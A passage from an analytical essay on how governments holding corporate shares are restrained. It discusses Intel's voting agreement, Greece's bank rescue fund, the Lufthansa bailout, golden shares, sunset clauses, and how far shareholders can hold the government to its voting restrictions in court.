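But the agreement equally protects directors who give in to the government. Suppose a president persuades Intel's board to keep an unprofitable factory open, and angry shareholders put up a rival slate. Commerce would have to support the sitting directors, which is what the president would want anyway. If the state held 9.9 percent of the shares, the rival slate would lose with 54 percent of the other holders' votes, even at full turnout. The government could also press the directors to nominate someone it trusted. If they did, the agreement would require Commerce to vote for the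 government's preferred candidate.

Directors who negotiate an agreement for the government to vote with the board have a personal interest in it, because it makes their removal less likely. They may therefore prefer it to non-voting stock, even though non-voting stock would restrain the government more completely and leave the other shareholders' power over the board intact.

A narrower agreement could avoid much of the problem. The state could vote with the board on routine business, but vote its shares in the same proportion as the other shareholders' whenever directors faced a rival slate or an organized campaign against them. It still could not remove directors on its own, but it also could not keep them in office against the other shareholders' wishes. Under Intel's terms, by contrast, a state with half the shares would let the directors choose their own successors.

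## Lists of matters on which the state keeps its vote

A government can give up its vote on most company business but still vote freely on a list of important decisions, called reserved matters. Greece's bank rescue fund voted under such a list from 2013, and Germany's stabilization fund accepted a looser version at Lufthansa in 2020. The most important item is the election and removal of directors. The US Treasury kept its vote on directors at Citigroup and General Motors in 2009, but the Greek fund gave it up at banks that had raised enough private money.

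### What a list leaves out

On most reserved matters, the state can only refuse proposals. It can block a merger, for example, but can't start one unless it may also vote on directors and has enough support to replace the board.

A list also needs a rule for decisions that nobody foresaw. A state that may vote only on the listed matters cannot vote on an unforeseen decision, while a state that may vote on everything except routine business can.

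Someone also has to decide whether a proposal falls under an item on the list. If the state decides this itself, it can interpret a vague item broadly, as the US government might at Intel.

### Greece's bank rescue fund

Greece created the Hellenic Financial Stability Fund (Ταμείο Χρηματοπιστωτικής Σταθερότητας) in July 2010 to support its banks, using money it had borrowed from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. The fund's annual report for 2022, *2022 Ετήσια Χρηματοοικονομική Έκθεση* (2023), lists five banks in its portfolio: National Bank of Greece, Piraeus Bank, Alpha Bank, Eurobank and Attica Bank.

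In the 2013 rescue of Greek banks, the Hellenic Financial Stability Fund's voting rights in each bank depended on how much private investors contributed. Its template for contracts with the banks, *Relationship Framework Agreement* (2013), covered cases where private investors had supplied at least 10 percent of the money. The fund then became the majority shareholder but had only restricted votes. If private investors supplied less, it kept its full vote. The restriction was therefore partly an inducement to invest, since investors who put up a tenth of the money could control the ordinary votes.

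National Bank of Greece narrowly passed this test. According to the European Commission, the bank raised €1,079 million by offering shares to investors, while the fund put in €8,677 million. Private money made up 11.1 percent of the total and exceeded the minimum by about €103 million.

Article 7A of the fund's law, Law 3864/2010, contains the list. In the version that the official gazette printed in 2015, Εφημερίς της Κυβερνήσεως's *Νόμος υπ' αριθ. 4340* (2015), the fund may vote its restricted shares only on these matters:

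- changes to the bank's charter, including increases and reductions of its capital;
- mergers, divisions, conversions, the extension of the company's life and its dissolution;
- transfers of assets, including sales of subsidiaries;
- anything else for which Greek company law requires more than an ordinary majority.

The list does not include electing directors. When shareholders vote on a matter that is not on the list, the restricted shares don't count toward the quorum or the majority. Excluding them avoids the flaw in the CARES Act's voting ban.

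Suppose the fund owned 80 percent of a bank, all in restricted shares. A private investor with slightly more than 10 percent could choose the directors, even if every other private shareholder objected. But the fund could pass a charter change alone, even one that needed a two-thirds majority.

A shareholder that can change a company's charter may be able to get around a ban on electing directors. The fund's representatives on a bank's board could require a shareholders' meeting and put items on its agenda. In principle, the fund could have proposed a charter change that shrank the board or altered how shareholders chose it, and passed the change with its own votes.

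The template's list was also slightly longer than the law's, because it included matters for which the bank's charter required a larger majority. The fund might have tried to add the removal of directors to those matters. A bank could have objected that the contract obliged the fund to respect the bank's business autonomy, and that a contract could not widen a limit set by law.

### Power without a shareholder vote

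The template let the fund appoint up to two representatives to a bank's board. They could veto dividends, the pay policy for directors and top managers, and decisions that might endanger depositors or seriously harm the bank's liquidity or solvency. They also approved the choice of chief financial officer and could have a board meeting adjourned for three business days while they waited for the fund's instructions.

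The bank needed the fund's written consent for its restructuring plan and for the auditor it proposed to shareholders. It also needed consent for large acquisitions, sales and investments outside the plan. The threshold for these was €50 million or 0.09 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are), whichever was lower. For a bank with €40 billion of such assets, the threshold was €36 million.

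In its *Annual Report 2012*, the Hellenic Financial Stability Fund described these contracts as protecting the banks' operational independence while giving the fund certain approval and veto rights. The fund used its consent power in November 2015, when it approved the final restructuring plans of Alpha Bank, Eurobank, National Bank of Greece and Piraeus Bank before the plans went to the finance ministry and the European Commission.

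The fund could not choose a bank's leaders, but it could block many of their decisions. Reading its list of reserved matters without the vetoes therefore gives a misleading picture of its influence.

### Getting the full vote back

The fund regained its full vote if a bank breached a material obligation under its restructuring plan. Under the 2013 template, the fund listed the obligations whose breach it reasonably considered material. Its governing body, the General Council, could also act on material breaches not on the list. The bank had a say only in how its performance was measured, and had to supply a certificate of compliance from an independent consultant twice a year.

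After a breach, the fund had to notify the bank and, if the bank could still remedy the breach, set a deadline. If the bank missed the deadline, the General Council could decide to lift the restriction, and the fund regained its full vote as soon as it notified the bank of the decision. A bank that disagreed could go to arbitration. Each side would appoint one arbitrator, those two would choose a third, and neither side could appeal against their ruling. The arbitration clause did not stop the fund from voting in the meantime, so the bank's board could have been replaced before the arbitrators ruled in the bank's favour.

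The fund was therefore the first to judge whether the restriction on its own vote still applied. This would be a serious weakness if a minister controlled the fund, but Greek law limited the finance minister's influence. Under the 2015 version of the law, the minister appointed the General Council's nine members from candidates that a selection committee had chosen. Seven appointments needed the agreement of the Euro Working Group, a committee of officials who prepare the meetings of euro-area finance ministers. The other two members were a representative of the finance ministry and a person named by the central bank.

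Ministers and members of parliament could not serve on the council. The finance minister could dismiss a member early only if the member was no longer eligible or the selection committee made a reasoned proposal. So to get the full vote at a particular bank, a prime minister would have needed both a breach by the bank and a council willing to act on it.

### A prime minister asks for the votes

Changing the law was the more direct route. In February 2015 the new Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, told parliament that the government would obtain full voting rights on the bank shares it held through the fund. Stockwatch's *Gov't eyes full rights in banks* (2015) reported that analysts thought parliament could change the law, but that doing so would reverse terms Greece had agreed with its creditors.

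The law of November 2015 did part of what Tsipras had announced. It gave the fund full votes on the shares it acquired in new rescues but kept the restriction on its older ones. Some older shares had carried full votes because the bank that issued them had not attracted enough private money. These became restricted if private investors supplied at least half of a later capital increase.

*Αιτιολογική Έκθεση* (2015), the explanatory report that accompanied the bill, describes a larger role for the fund in running the banks. The fund would regularly assess the banks' managers to make sure they made the best use of taxpayers' money. The implied complaint about the 2013 arrangement was fair, since the public had provided most of the capital but private shareholders chose the boards.

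The older restriction probably survived mainly because of the government's lenders. The same law required the fund to comply with Greece's loan agreements of 2012 and 2015. A parliamentary majority could have repealed the restriction, but that would have risked a dispute with the lenders.

After 2015 the fund could hold both restricted and full-vote shares in the same bank, and the law treated any sale to private investors as coming from the restricted shares first. If a bank has 200 million shares, and the fund owns 60 million restricted shares and 40 million with full votes, the fund has 40 million of the 140 million votes on directors, or 28.6 percent. If it sells 50 million restricted shares to private investors, those shares regain their votes, and the fund has 40 million of 190 million votes, or 21.1 percent. Selling the two kinds in proportion would have left it with 11.8 percent.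 The fund could therefore sell half its stake and keep about three-quarters of its voting power in board elections.

A 2022 reform again amended article 7A and the rules on who runs the fund. The Hellenic Parliament's bill, *Αναμόρφωση του θεσμικού πλαισίου λειτουργίας του Ταμείου Χρηματοπιστωτικής Σταθερότητας*, replaced the General Council and the executive committee with a single board of nine. The finance minister appointed its members, and six of them needed the Euro Working Group's agreement, one fewer than on the old council. The bill also made selling the bank shares one of the fund's two purposes, with the end of 2025 as its closing date. It allowed the fund to vote bank shares owned by other public bodies, if a law or those bodies gave it the task. This put more public votes under an institution with some independence from ministers, though it could also increase the state's combined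 weight.

### Lufthansa

Germany's Economic Stabilization Fund rescued Lufthansa in 2020 with a package of up to €9 billion. Lufthansa (2020) announced in May that the fund would pay about €300 million for new shares that gave it 20 percent of the company. Most of the remaining money would come as loans and "silent participations", a form of investment without ordinary shares. The fund promised not to vote on "the usual resolutions of ordinary Annual General Meetings" except in a takeover. It also promised to sell its shares by the end of 2023 if certain conditions were met.

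This list describes the votes the fund gives up rather than those it keeps, so the fund is free to vote on everything else. During the talks, Lufthansa had said that the fund intended to vote only in exceptional cases, such as to protect the company against a takeover. The final terms turned that intention into a commitment but apparently covered fewer votes. Under those terms, the fund could have voted at an extraordinary meeting called by a dissatisfied investor, whether or not the case was exceptional.

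The announcement did not define a usual resolution. At a German company, shareholders elect members of the supervisory board, which appoints the executives who manage the business. Filling a vacant seat on that board at an annual meeting looks fairly usual, but removing a member during a dispute does not. On that reading, the fund gave up its vote in routine elections and kept it for votes that might change who ran the airline.

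How much the promise mattered depended on turnout, which was low. Aviation24.be reported that shareholders with 33 percent of the capital took part in the annual meeting of May 2020. If the fund had voted its 20 percent stake and 33 percent of the other shares had voted, it would have cast 43 percent of the votes. It would then have needed only 12 percent of the other votes to win an ordinary resolution.

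The fund's abstention would have helped another large shareholder. According to the same report, that shareholder, a private investor, had built up a stake of more than 15 percent, which the new shares would reduce to about 12 percent. At the same turnout, the investor would have had about 45 percent of the votes if the fund abstained and 26 percent if it voted.

In a takeover, the fund could vote and also raise its stake to 25 percent plus one share, which is normally a blocking minority in Germany. If turnout among the other holders were 33 percent, that stake would be a narrow majority of the votes cast, although turnout would probably be far higher during a takeover battle. The announcement also did not specify who decided when a takeover had begun.

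The German government had influence over the supervisory board without using the fund's votes. The government and the company would agree on two of the board's members, one of whom would join the audit committee. These two members would hear about important plans early and could argue against them, but they could not control the board. Lufthansa's shareholders approved the capital increase at an extraordinary meeting, along with rights that let the fund convert parts of its silent participations into shares (*Shareholders pave the way for stabilization measures*).

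### Decisions that Finland reserves for parliament

Finland uses a list to divide power within the state, so it limits the executive and leaves the state's own voting rights intact. The rules are in Prime Minister's Office, Finland's *State Shareholdings and Ownership Steering Act* (2007). As parliament originally passed it, the Act split decisions among three levels:

| Who decides | Decisions |
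|---|---|
| Parliament | Giving up sole ownership or a majority; most purchases that give the state a majority; sales well below fair value |
| The full cabinet | Other purchases and sales of shares; mergers; voluntary liquidation; changes of at least five percentage points in the state's share of the votes |
| The responsible ministry | How the state votes at shareholders' meetings, including on directors |

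The Act in the first row can restrict votes as well as sales. It applies when the state, as a shareholder, approves a company decision that changes the state's share of the votes. Suppose the state owns 55 of a company's 100 shares and the board proposes to issue 20 new ones to private investors. The state's stake would fall to 45.8 percent, so its representative would need parliament's consent to vote for the plan, but could vote against it without asking anyone.

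The government needed parliament's consent to take a new majority holding, except when the state invested no additional assets, when it obtained the majority through an exchange of shares, or when the company was small or medium-sized. It could sell part of a minority stake without parliament's consent unless the price was substantially below fair value.

Finland's parliament later amended the law's section on parliament's own powers and parts of three other sections (Riksdagen, 2016). *State ownership steering and ownership policy*, from the Finnish Prime Minister's Office, still describes the law as dividing power between government and parliament over decisions to gain or give up control of a company.

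The Finnish list does little to limit a prime minister's influence over company boards. According to Suomi.fi's *State business operations*, the Prime Minister's Office is the ministry in charge of the state's holdings, the state has shares in about 70 companies, and those it controls include the airline Finnair and the energy company Fortum. Under the 2007 text, a prime minister could have had the state vote out Finnair's directors without consulting parliament, but could not have sold the state's majority.

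That division makes sense if the main danger is that a government will sell public property cheaply or nationalize a company without permission, but it is the wrong way around if the danger is political interference. A legislature worried about interference could use the same technique to reserve for itself, or for an independent body, the decision to vote against sitting directors.

### Comparing the lists

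The table shows the matters on which each government or fund could vote as it wished. The Lufthansa entries are partly inferred from what a "usual" resolution is likely to be.

| Decision | Citigroup | General Motors after its public offering | Greek fund's restricted shares | Lufthansa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electing and removing directors | Yes | Yes, but it had to support the trust's nominee | No | Probably only in unusual cases |
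| Mergers | Yes | Yes, if control changed | Yes | Probably |
| Charter changes | Yes | Only on directors or control | Yes | Unclear |
| Issuing shares | Yes | Generally no | Yes | Unclear |
| Selling major assets | If all or nearly all | Only if control changed | Yes, including subsidiaries | Probably |
| Executive pay | No | No | No, but its board representatives had a veto | Probably not |

Citigroup's list hardly weakened the Treasury in a fight over the board. If the other holders had voted 75 percent of their shares, the Treasury's side would have needed about a quarter of those votes to win, the same share as without the restriction.

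Only the Greek list clearly excluded votes on directors, although the public had provided up to nine-tenths of the new capital. The fund's vetoes and consent rights partly made up for this, but they also involved officials in decisions on pay, auditors and €36 million deals.

A narrower design would let the state vote only against a reserved matter. Its shares would count if it opposed a merger, a charter change or a large sale, and drop out of the total if it did not. The state could then protect the value of its stake, but it could not rewrite the charter to gain control of the board, as the Greek fund might have done. It could still ask for something in return for letting a merger pass, though a shorter list would give it fewer chances to do so.

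## Clauses that end a stake or a restriction on a set date

A sunset clause ends a right, a stake or a restriction on a set date or event. A state loses influence over a company when it has to give up special rights or sell its shares by a certain date, but it gets its votes back when a voting restriction runs out. Britain put end dates on many of the rights it kept in privatized companies, and Germany and Greece promised to sell shares they had bought in rescues. Most of these rights and stakes ended on time or early, although the Greek state still owns part of two banks.

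### British special shares

When Britain sold its state-owned industries, it often kept a special share, or golden share, in the new company. According to Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament, the share was usually worth £1 and carried a few specific powers, such as enforcing a limit on how much of the company one investor could own.

In January 1995 the government held special shares in 30 companies, and 14 of the shares had an expiry date (Hansard, 1995). Twelve of those 14 were in regional electricity companies and had the same expiry date, March 31, 1995. By November 1998 all twelve had gone, and the government still held 20 of the 51 special shares it had issued (Hansard, 1998). Of those 20, 17 had no time limit, one expired in 1999, and two, in naval dockyards, lasted until nuclear works were complete. An end date tied to an event like this can move later without anyone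 deciding to extend it.

The government could sometimes postpone the date on which a special share expired. A minister explained in Hansard (1988) that a company normally redeemed its special share when the government asked it to. Jaguar, however, had to redeem its share on December 31, 1990, whatever the government wanted. Enterprise Oil had to redeem its share at the end of 1988, unless circumstances allowed the government to choose a later date.

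The government could also give up its rights early. Jaguar's articles barred anyone from holding more than 15 percent of its shares, and shareholders could not lift that limit without the government's written consent. In October 1989, with other carmakers interested in buying Jaguar, the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, announced that he would consent if shareholders approved the change by the required 75 percent majority. The opposition asked why he had not used the share to get assurances from the bidders. In Hansard (1989), Ridley replied that this would have been wrong, and that he would have no power over any bid made after the share expired. A veto does lose bargaining value as its end date approaches, but his second reason is weaker than it sounds, because the share had 14 months left and a bidder in a hurry might have conceded something for earlier consent.

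The end of a special share did not necessarily open the company to a takeover. Welsh Water redeemed the government's share on time at the end of 1994, but its articles still barred anyone from owning more than 15 percent of the voting shares (Hansard 1995). From then on, shareholders could remove the limit with a 75 percent vote. In the electricity industry, the government had lost its veto as a shareholder but still had a similar power as a regulator under merger law. It halted a £14 billion wave of takeovers by referring two of the biggest bids to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, Fagan and Rodgers reported in the *Independent*.

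### The EU's rules on pandemic rescues

In May 2020 the European Union set conditions for governments that wanted to buy shares in companies hurt by the pandemic. The European Commission's *Amendment to the Temporary Framework for State aid measures* (2020) set no date by which a government had to sell. It made delay expensive for the company instead:

- If the state had not sold at least 40 percent of its stake after four years, its return had to rise by at least a tenth, for example through extra shares.
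- If it had not sold everything after six years, its return had to rise again.
- If it still held 15 percent or more of a listed company's equity after six years, the government had to submit a restructuring plan to the Commission for approval.

Until a company had repaid all the aid, it also could not pay dividends or buy back shares from private investors.

The price of buying out the state also rose. The company had to pay the market price or the state's original investment plus interest, whichever was higher, and the interest rate increased over time. If the base rate were zero and interest did not compound, a large company that received €100 million would have to pay at least €122.5 million to buy out the state after four years and €147.5 million after seven.

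These penalties encourage a company to buy out the state, but they also reward the state for keeping its shares. In the Commission's example, a government that owns 40 percent of a company and sells none of its shares gets 44 percent after four years and 48 percent after six. If 75 percent of the other shares vote, the government's share of the votes cast rises from 47 percent to 51 percent and then to 55 percent, so the first penalty would give it control of ordinary votes. The rule was sensible for the Commission's purpose of keeping companies from growing comfortable with cheap public money, but it would be a poor way to restrain a government that wanted to run the company, unless the extra return came in cash or non-voting shares.

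### Lufthansa

The German stabilization fund promised to sell its 20 percent of Lufthansa by the end of 2023 if Lufthansa repaid the fund's silent participations and the shares could be sold for at least €2.56 each plus 12 percent annual interest. By the deadline, that minimum would have been about €3.64 with simple interest or €3.81 with compound interest. If the airline had done badly, the fund could have kept its stake indefinitely without breaking its promise.

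Lufthansa had good reasons to repay. Interest on the silent participations was due to rise from 4 percent in 2020 and 2021 to 9.5 percent in 2027, and if the company failed to pay it, the fund could eventually convert part of its investment into more shares.

The timetable changed when the airline raised new capital in September 2021. According to Lufthansa Group's *Deutsche Lufthansa AG decides on EUR 2.1 billion capital increase* (2021), if the fund took part, it could not start selling for six months and had to finish within 24 months, as long as the company repaid the silent participations. The announcement mentioned no minimum price. Lufthansa repaid or cancelled all its German government loans and silent participations by November, so the fund had to finish selling by October 2023.

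The fund sold its last 6.2 percent in September 2022, about a year before the deadline and with an overall surplus (Lufthansa Group's *Stabilization of Deutsche Lufthansa AG successfully completed*). The sale ended the limits on the company's conduct. These had included a suspension of interest payments on one of its bonds, and Lufthansa Group (2022) announced that it could now make those payments. The managers therefore wanted the state out, and the fund could leave at a profit. Because the fund left early, the case doesn't show whether the deadline would have forced out a government that wanted to stay.

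The deal did not include the rising return that the EU rules described, and two rival airlines, Ryanair and Condor, challenged the Commission's approval in court. In 2023 the EU's General Court agreed with them on this point, among others. The Commission had argued that the low price Germany paid for its shares gave the company enough incentive to buy out the state. The judges answered that a share price can fall as well as rise, so a low purchase price does not necessarily give a company more reason to do so as time passes (Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the decision of the Commission* (2023)).

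The higher court disagreed in April 2026, holding that the Commission could accept other incentives if their overall effect was similar. Lexxion's *The Extent of the Discretion of the European Commission* explains that the judges thought it plausible that the discount, the rising interest, the risk of conversion and the limits on conduct would together have such an effect. They still upheld the annulment because of how the deal priced shares on conversion (Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the Commission’s decision* (2026)).

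Competitors could challenge the exit terms, but both rulings came after the fund had sold its whole stake, much too late to affect how long the state remained a shareholder. The Commission's own investigation, open since 2024, is meant to lead to a new decision, according to ch-aviation's *EU court upholds illegality of COVID aid to Lufthansa* (2026).

### The end of the Greek rescue fund

The Hellenic Financial Stability Fund aimed to sell its bank shares by the end of 2025, its own closing date, but promised only "all reasonable efforts" to sell them all (AMNA's *HFSF's divestment strategy will contribute to banking system stability*).

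Greece's bank bailout fund sold most of its bank shares within about a year. Cyprus Mail's *Greek state bank bailout fund sells 9 per cent of Alpha Bank* (2023) reported that the fund sold its last 1.4 percent of Eurobank in October 2023 and its stake in Alpha Bank soon afterwards. It sold its entire 27 percent stake in Piraeus Bank in March 2024, according to Euromoney's *The world's best bank transformation* (2024). It had owned as much as 84.39 percent of National Bank of Greece in 2013, and sold 22 percent of the bank in November 2023 and another 10 percent in October 2024 (Milbank 2024). Greece's recovery probably contributed more to these sales than the deadline did, since investors were by then paying good prices. UniCredit, an Italian bank, paid 9.4 percent more for the Alpha shares than their market price before the deal became public.

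The government then closed the fund a year early, before the fund had sold all its holdings. On December 31, 2024, the fund's remaining 8.39 percent of National Bank of Greece passed to a state holding company now called Growthfund. The state's total stake in the bank did not change, according to National Bank of Greece's *Notification of important changes concerning voting rights* (2025). Growthfund also took over 36.16 percent of Attica Bank.

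By September 2026 the holding in National Bank of Greece had risen to 8.5 percent, because the bank had reduced its number of shares (National Bank of Greece's *NBG's shareholder structure*). The new owner's 99-year term runs into the next century, according to Growthfund's *2024 CGC Annual Report* (2026), so it doesn't force an early sale. The sunset clause therefore ended an institution but left a small part of its portfolio with the state.

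A transfer like this can also affect a voting restriction. Growthfund inherited the old fund's liabilities along with its rights, so contractual limits on the shares would presumably have bound it too. A statute that restricts only a named fund might not apply to whoever takes over its shares, so it is safer for the statute to cover any public body that holds them.

### Restrictions that run out

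Voting restrictions can end when the stake shrinks, when the shares change hands or after a number of years.

Ending a restriction when the stake falls below a threshold does little harm if the threshold is low. General Motors' agreement released a holder that owned less than 2 percent, which would be under 3 percent of the votes cast if three-quarters of the other shares voted. A high threshold can give the state more voting power when it sells shares. If an agreement bars a government from voting until its stake falls below 20 percent, a government with 21 percent has no votes, but after selling two percentage points it can cast 24 percent of the votes at the same turnout. The agreement would also have to apply again if the government later bought more shares.

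Ending a voting restriction when the government transfers its shares, as at Intel, makes sense if the buyer is private and expects ordinary voting rights. The restriction should continue if the shares move from one part of the state to another.

A fixed number of years is the riskiest choice. If a president accepts a five-year limit in the first year of a four-year term, it binds that president for the rest of the term and expires partway through the next one. A fixed period also fits poorly with a promise to sell. If the state must sell its shares within five years and its voting restriction also lasts five years, extending the sale deadline lets the state keep its shares and vote them freely once the restriction ends. A restriction that lasts as long as the stake avoids this problem.

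### Who can move the date

A deadline restrains a government only if the government can't extend it alone. At Enterprise Oil, the state could choose a later date in certain circumstances, so the strength of the deadline depended largely on how the articles defined those circumstances. At Lufthansa, the fund and the company agreed to bring the final date forward by about two months, but a weaker company might have agreed to a delay, particularly if it still needed the state's money.

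Part of Greece's plan needed the consent of its European lenders, who had to agree before anyone else could take over the fund's rights and obligations under their loans. They consented in November 2024 (European Stability Mechanism's *ESM and EFSF approve merger of HFSF with HCAP* (2024)). The lenders wanted to protect their position as creditors, and moving the bank shares to another public owner did not threaten it. An outside body's consent is a useful safeguard only when that body cares about what the deadline is meant to protect.

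Emergency powers often last longer than first intended. The EU's pandemic rules initially allowed governments to recapitalize companies until June 30, 2021. In October 2020 the Commission extended that deadline to September 30, 2021, as Agence Europe's *European Commission extends Temporary Framework in context of Covid-19* (2020) reported. The extension gave governments more time to make these investments but did not give them longer to exit.

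The rules for extension should depend on what is due to end. Extending a stake or a special right leaves the state with more power, so it should require a new statute or the consent of someone independent. The government might as well be free to extend a voting restriction on its own, since that leaves the state with less power.

### Deadlines with a penalty

A deadline without a penalty depends on the government wanting to be seen keeping its word. Neither the Greek fund's promise of reasonable efforts nor the US Treasury's 2009 promise to sell its rescue stakes as soon as practicable carried a penalty, and the Treasury's promise did not name a date. Both governments wanted to leave and sold nearly all their shares, so we can learn little from these cases about a government that wants to stay.

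If a government is reluctant to sell, the penalty has to fall on the state. The simplest penalty would be the rule that Gilson and Milhaupt proposed for foreign states, applied only from the set date. The state's shares would then have no votes until a private investor bought them. A government with 40 percent of a company would go from 47 percent of the votes cast to none, but it would keep its dividends and could wait for a good price. Being able to wait answers the main objection to a fixed date for selling, that buyers will offer less because they know the state has to sell.

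If the rule were in a Delaware company's charter, the government might try to remove it before the date arrived. With 40 percent of the shares, it would need the board's support and votes from just over 10 percent more of the shares. The rule would be safer if changing it also required approval from a majority of the private shareholders.

### American stakes without an exit date

Klaassen describes the federal government's recent stakes as bids for control that, unlike past bailouts, have no exit strategy. Intel did not need rescuing from a temporary crisis, so there is no obvious point at which the government's reason for owning the shares will end. Intel's agreement with the Commerce Department does not require the department to sell its shares. The warrant has a five-year limit, but this ends only the government's right to buy more shares.

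Without an exit date, each new president inherits the government's votes. At Intel, each also inherits the duty to vote with the board. If a deal gives the government votes without restricting their use, a president who took the stake as a passive investor cannot stop a successor from using it differently. Congress could set an exit date by statute for the whole portfolio. It would have to allow enough time to sell the shares and specify what happens to the votes on any that remain unsold.

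## Who can hold a government to a voting restriction

If the Commerce Department broke its agreement and voted its Intel shares against the company's directors, Intel could sue, but it might win only money. Intel's other shareholders have no rights under the agreement. Most American restrictions that rest on a government's promise have the same weaknesses. A limit written into the shares is stronger because it takes effect without a lawsuit.

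### Limits that need no lawsuit

If a government holds non-voting stock and submits a ballot anyway, the inspectors of election do not count it. To challenge that decision, the government would have to sue and argue that its shares should carry votes. Its legal privileges would be of little help, because they mainly protect it from being sued.

If the restriction is a promise by the government, the inspectors still count votes that break it, and the company has to persuade a judge to undo the result. If those votes have replaced the board, the directors most likely to complain are gone, and the new ones control the company's side of the case and can drop it.

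Citigroup and General Motors had some protection against the government breaking its voting restriction, because the companies themselves could cast the government votes that had to be split in the same proportions as other shareholders' votes. Intel lacks this power. If its chair told the inspectors of election to ignore the Commerce Department's ballot, the instruction would rest only on a contract, and the government or a losing candidate could challenge the result.

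Even when share terms prevent a board from giving votes to the government's existing shares, the board may be able to replace them with voting shares. If a Delaware company's charter authorizes more ordinary shares than the company has issued, its directors can usually swap some of the unissued shares for the government's non-voting stock without amending the charter. Stock exchange rules may require a shareholder vote if the swap is large. A charter could prevent such swaps by barring the company from issuing voting shares to a public body unless the private shareholders approve.

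### What sovereign immunity leaves open

Under sovereign immunity, a government can be sued only where it has consented. In the United States, Congress gives that consent by statute, and an agency cannot give it by contract. The Commerce Department's agreement with Intel names two federal courts for disputes, but that provision alone does not allow them to hear every claim or grant every remedy.

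In *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, a 2010 article about Delaware, the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock described the three main statutes that waive immunity.

| Statute | Claims it allows | What a successful plaintiff can get |
|---|---|---|
| Tucker Act | Claims based on the Constitution, a federal statute or regulation, or a contract with the United States | Normally only money |
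| Administrative Procedure Act | Claims that an agency acted unlawfully | An order to act or stop, but no damages |
| Federal Tort Claims Act | Claims for wrongs such as negligence | Money, unless the official was exercising discretion |

If Commerce broke its voting agreement with Intel, the company could sue for breach of contract under the Tucker Act in the Court of Federal Claims. With some exceptions, that court can award only money, a limit the legal blog inversecondemnation noted in its account of the AIG litigation. Intel would prefer an order that stopped Commerce from voting against the board. It could ask the federal district court in Washington for one under the Administrative Procedure Act, but federal courts have generally refused to use that Act to make the government perform a contract. They reason that Congress chose money as the remedy when it passed the Tucker Act. Intel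 could reply that a duty to vote is different from a duty to pay, and a court might agree.

Damages would be a poor substitute. If Commerce's votes put three new directors on the board, Intel would have to prove how much money it lost by having them instead of the directors they replaced. That amount could easily be zero, even if the new directors went on to dismiss the chief executive.

A statutory ban makes it easier to get a court order, because the claim does not depend on a contract. If the Treasury voted common stock acquired under the 2020 CARES Act, someone could ask a court to set the vote aside as unlawful. Kahan and Rock warned that the government might answer such suits by arguing that Congress had left the matter to the agency's discretion, as the 2008 bailout law arguably did. This defense would be much weaker under the CARES Act, because its flat ban leaves the Treasury no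 discretion over votes.

The harder problem with a statute is standing, the requirement that plaintiffs show a concrete injury of their own that the court can remedy. A candidate who lost a board seat because of the Treasury's votes would have a good argument for standing, as would a shareholder whose side lost by fewer votes than the Treasury cast. A taxpayer who only objected to the government's conduct would almost certainly not have standing. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by giving the company, its shareholders and losing candidates an express right to sue, but it cannot create standing for people who have suffered no concrete harm.

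### Kahan and Rock's argument

Ordinary company law protects minority shareholders against a private owner who controls the company. Suppose an investor owns 60 percent of a lender and 80 percent of a carmaker, and presses the lender to make cheap loans to the carmaker. Every $1 million shifted to the carmaker this way costs the investor $600,000 and brings in $800,000, while the lender's other shareholders lose $400,000. As Kahan and Rock explained, a Delaware court would ask whether both the price and the process were fair, and could stop the loans or award damages.

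If the Treasury owned the same shares, it could move the case to federal court, and the claim would have to fit one of the three statutes above. Kahan and Rock thought such a claim had poor prospects under all three. They wrote that no rational lawyer would bring a claim under the tort statute for a share of the winnings, even for a clear breach of the duty of loyalty.

Kahan and Rock then considered a suit against the lender's directors, who owe duties to every shareholder no matter who elected them. The charter would probably excuse the directors from paying damages if they acted in good faith. The directors could also argue that pleasing the government was good for the company, since a hostile government could do it much more harm than a few cheap loans would. Kahan and Rock found that Delaware law had not settled whether this argument would work. Asking a court to block the loans looked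 more promising, because the terms could be unfair even if the directors had acted honestly.

That remedy would not help enforce a voting restriction, because electing a director is not a deal between the government and the company. It is also less relevant to small stakes. Under a 2025 amendment to Delaware's company law, a shareholder with less than a third of the votes does not count as controlling the company, so these duties would not apply to Commerce at Intel.

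Kahan and Rock also advised Delaware's courts to avoid a confrontation with Washington by using a procedural rule that lets a judge dismiss a case if someone who ought to be a party cannot be brought into it. Delaware was protecting its position as the main source of American company law, which Congress could take away. The advice was sensible for the state, but following it would leave shareholders with one less place to sue.

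Their broader article, *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder* (2011), concluded that federal control largely displaces Delaware's restrictions on a dominant owner and that federal law does little to replace them. In a summary of the article, they wrote that they had examined non-voting stock, independent directors, trusts and separate management companies, in the United States and elsewhere, and that none offered minority shareholders robust protection from political interference. The remaining options, they wrote, were to develop new ways to hold the government to account or to end its control quickly.

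One reply to Kahan and Rock is that their test is very demanding. Non-voting stock stops the government from voting but doesn't stop an official from telephoning the chief executive, so it can be an effective voting restriction and still fail to keep politics out of the company. Another reply is that the Treasury largely kept its promises at Citigroup and General Motors without a court order. Kahan and Rock themselves saw no evidence that the government had taken its stakes to exercise control. But in 2009 the Treasury was keen to sell those stakes.

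### The AIG shareholders' lawsuit

The rescue of the insurer AIG shows how hard it is for shareholders to sue the federal government over a company's shares. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent AIG $85 billion, and the government received a majority stake as part of the deal, according to the appeal court's opinion (Prost, 2017). Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued on behalf of itself and other shareholders.

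Starr made two sets of claims, according to Mintz's *Federal Circuit Rules Starr International Lacks Standing* (2017). It argued that the Federal Reserve Act did not allow the government to take shares in return for a loan. It also objected to a later reverse stock split, which combines several shares into one. Such a split can let a company issue new shares without exceeding the limit in its charter. Starr alleged that the government had engineered the split so that it could convert its preferred stock into common stock without a shareholder vote that might have blocked the conversion.

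The trial court agreed that the government had taken the shares illegally, but it awarded Starr nothing and rejected the stock-split claims (Justia's *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017)). Starr lost the finding of illegality on appeal, because the judges held that any injury from the government's acquisition was to AIG and only AIG could sue over it. They noted that AIG had "exercised its business judgment and declined to prosecute this lawsuit" (quoted in JURIST's *Appeals court upholds AIG bailout* (2017)). AIG's board made that decision in January 2013, the month after the Treasury sold its last AIG shares, so a company may choose not to sue even when the government no longer owns any of it.

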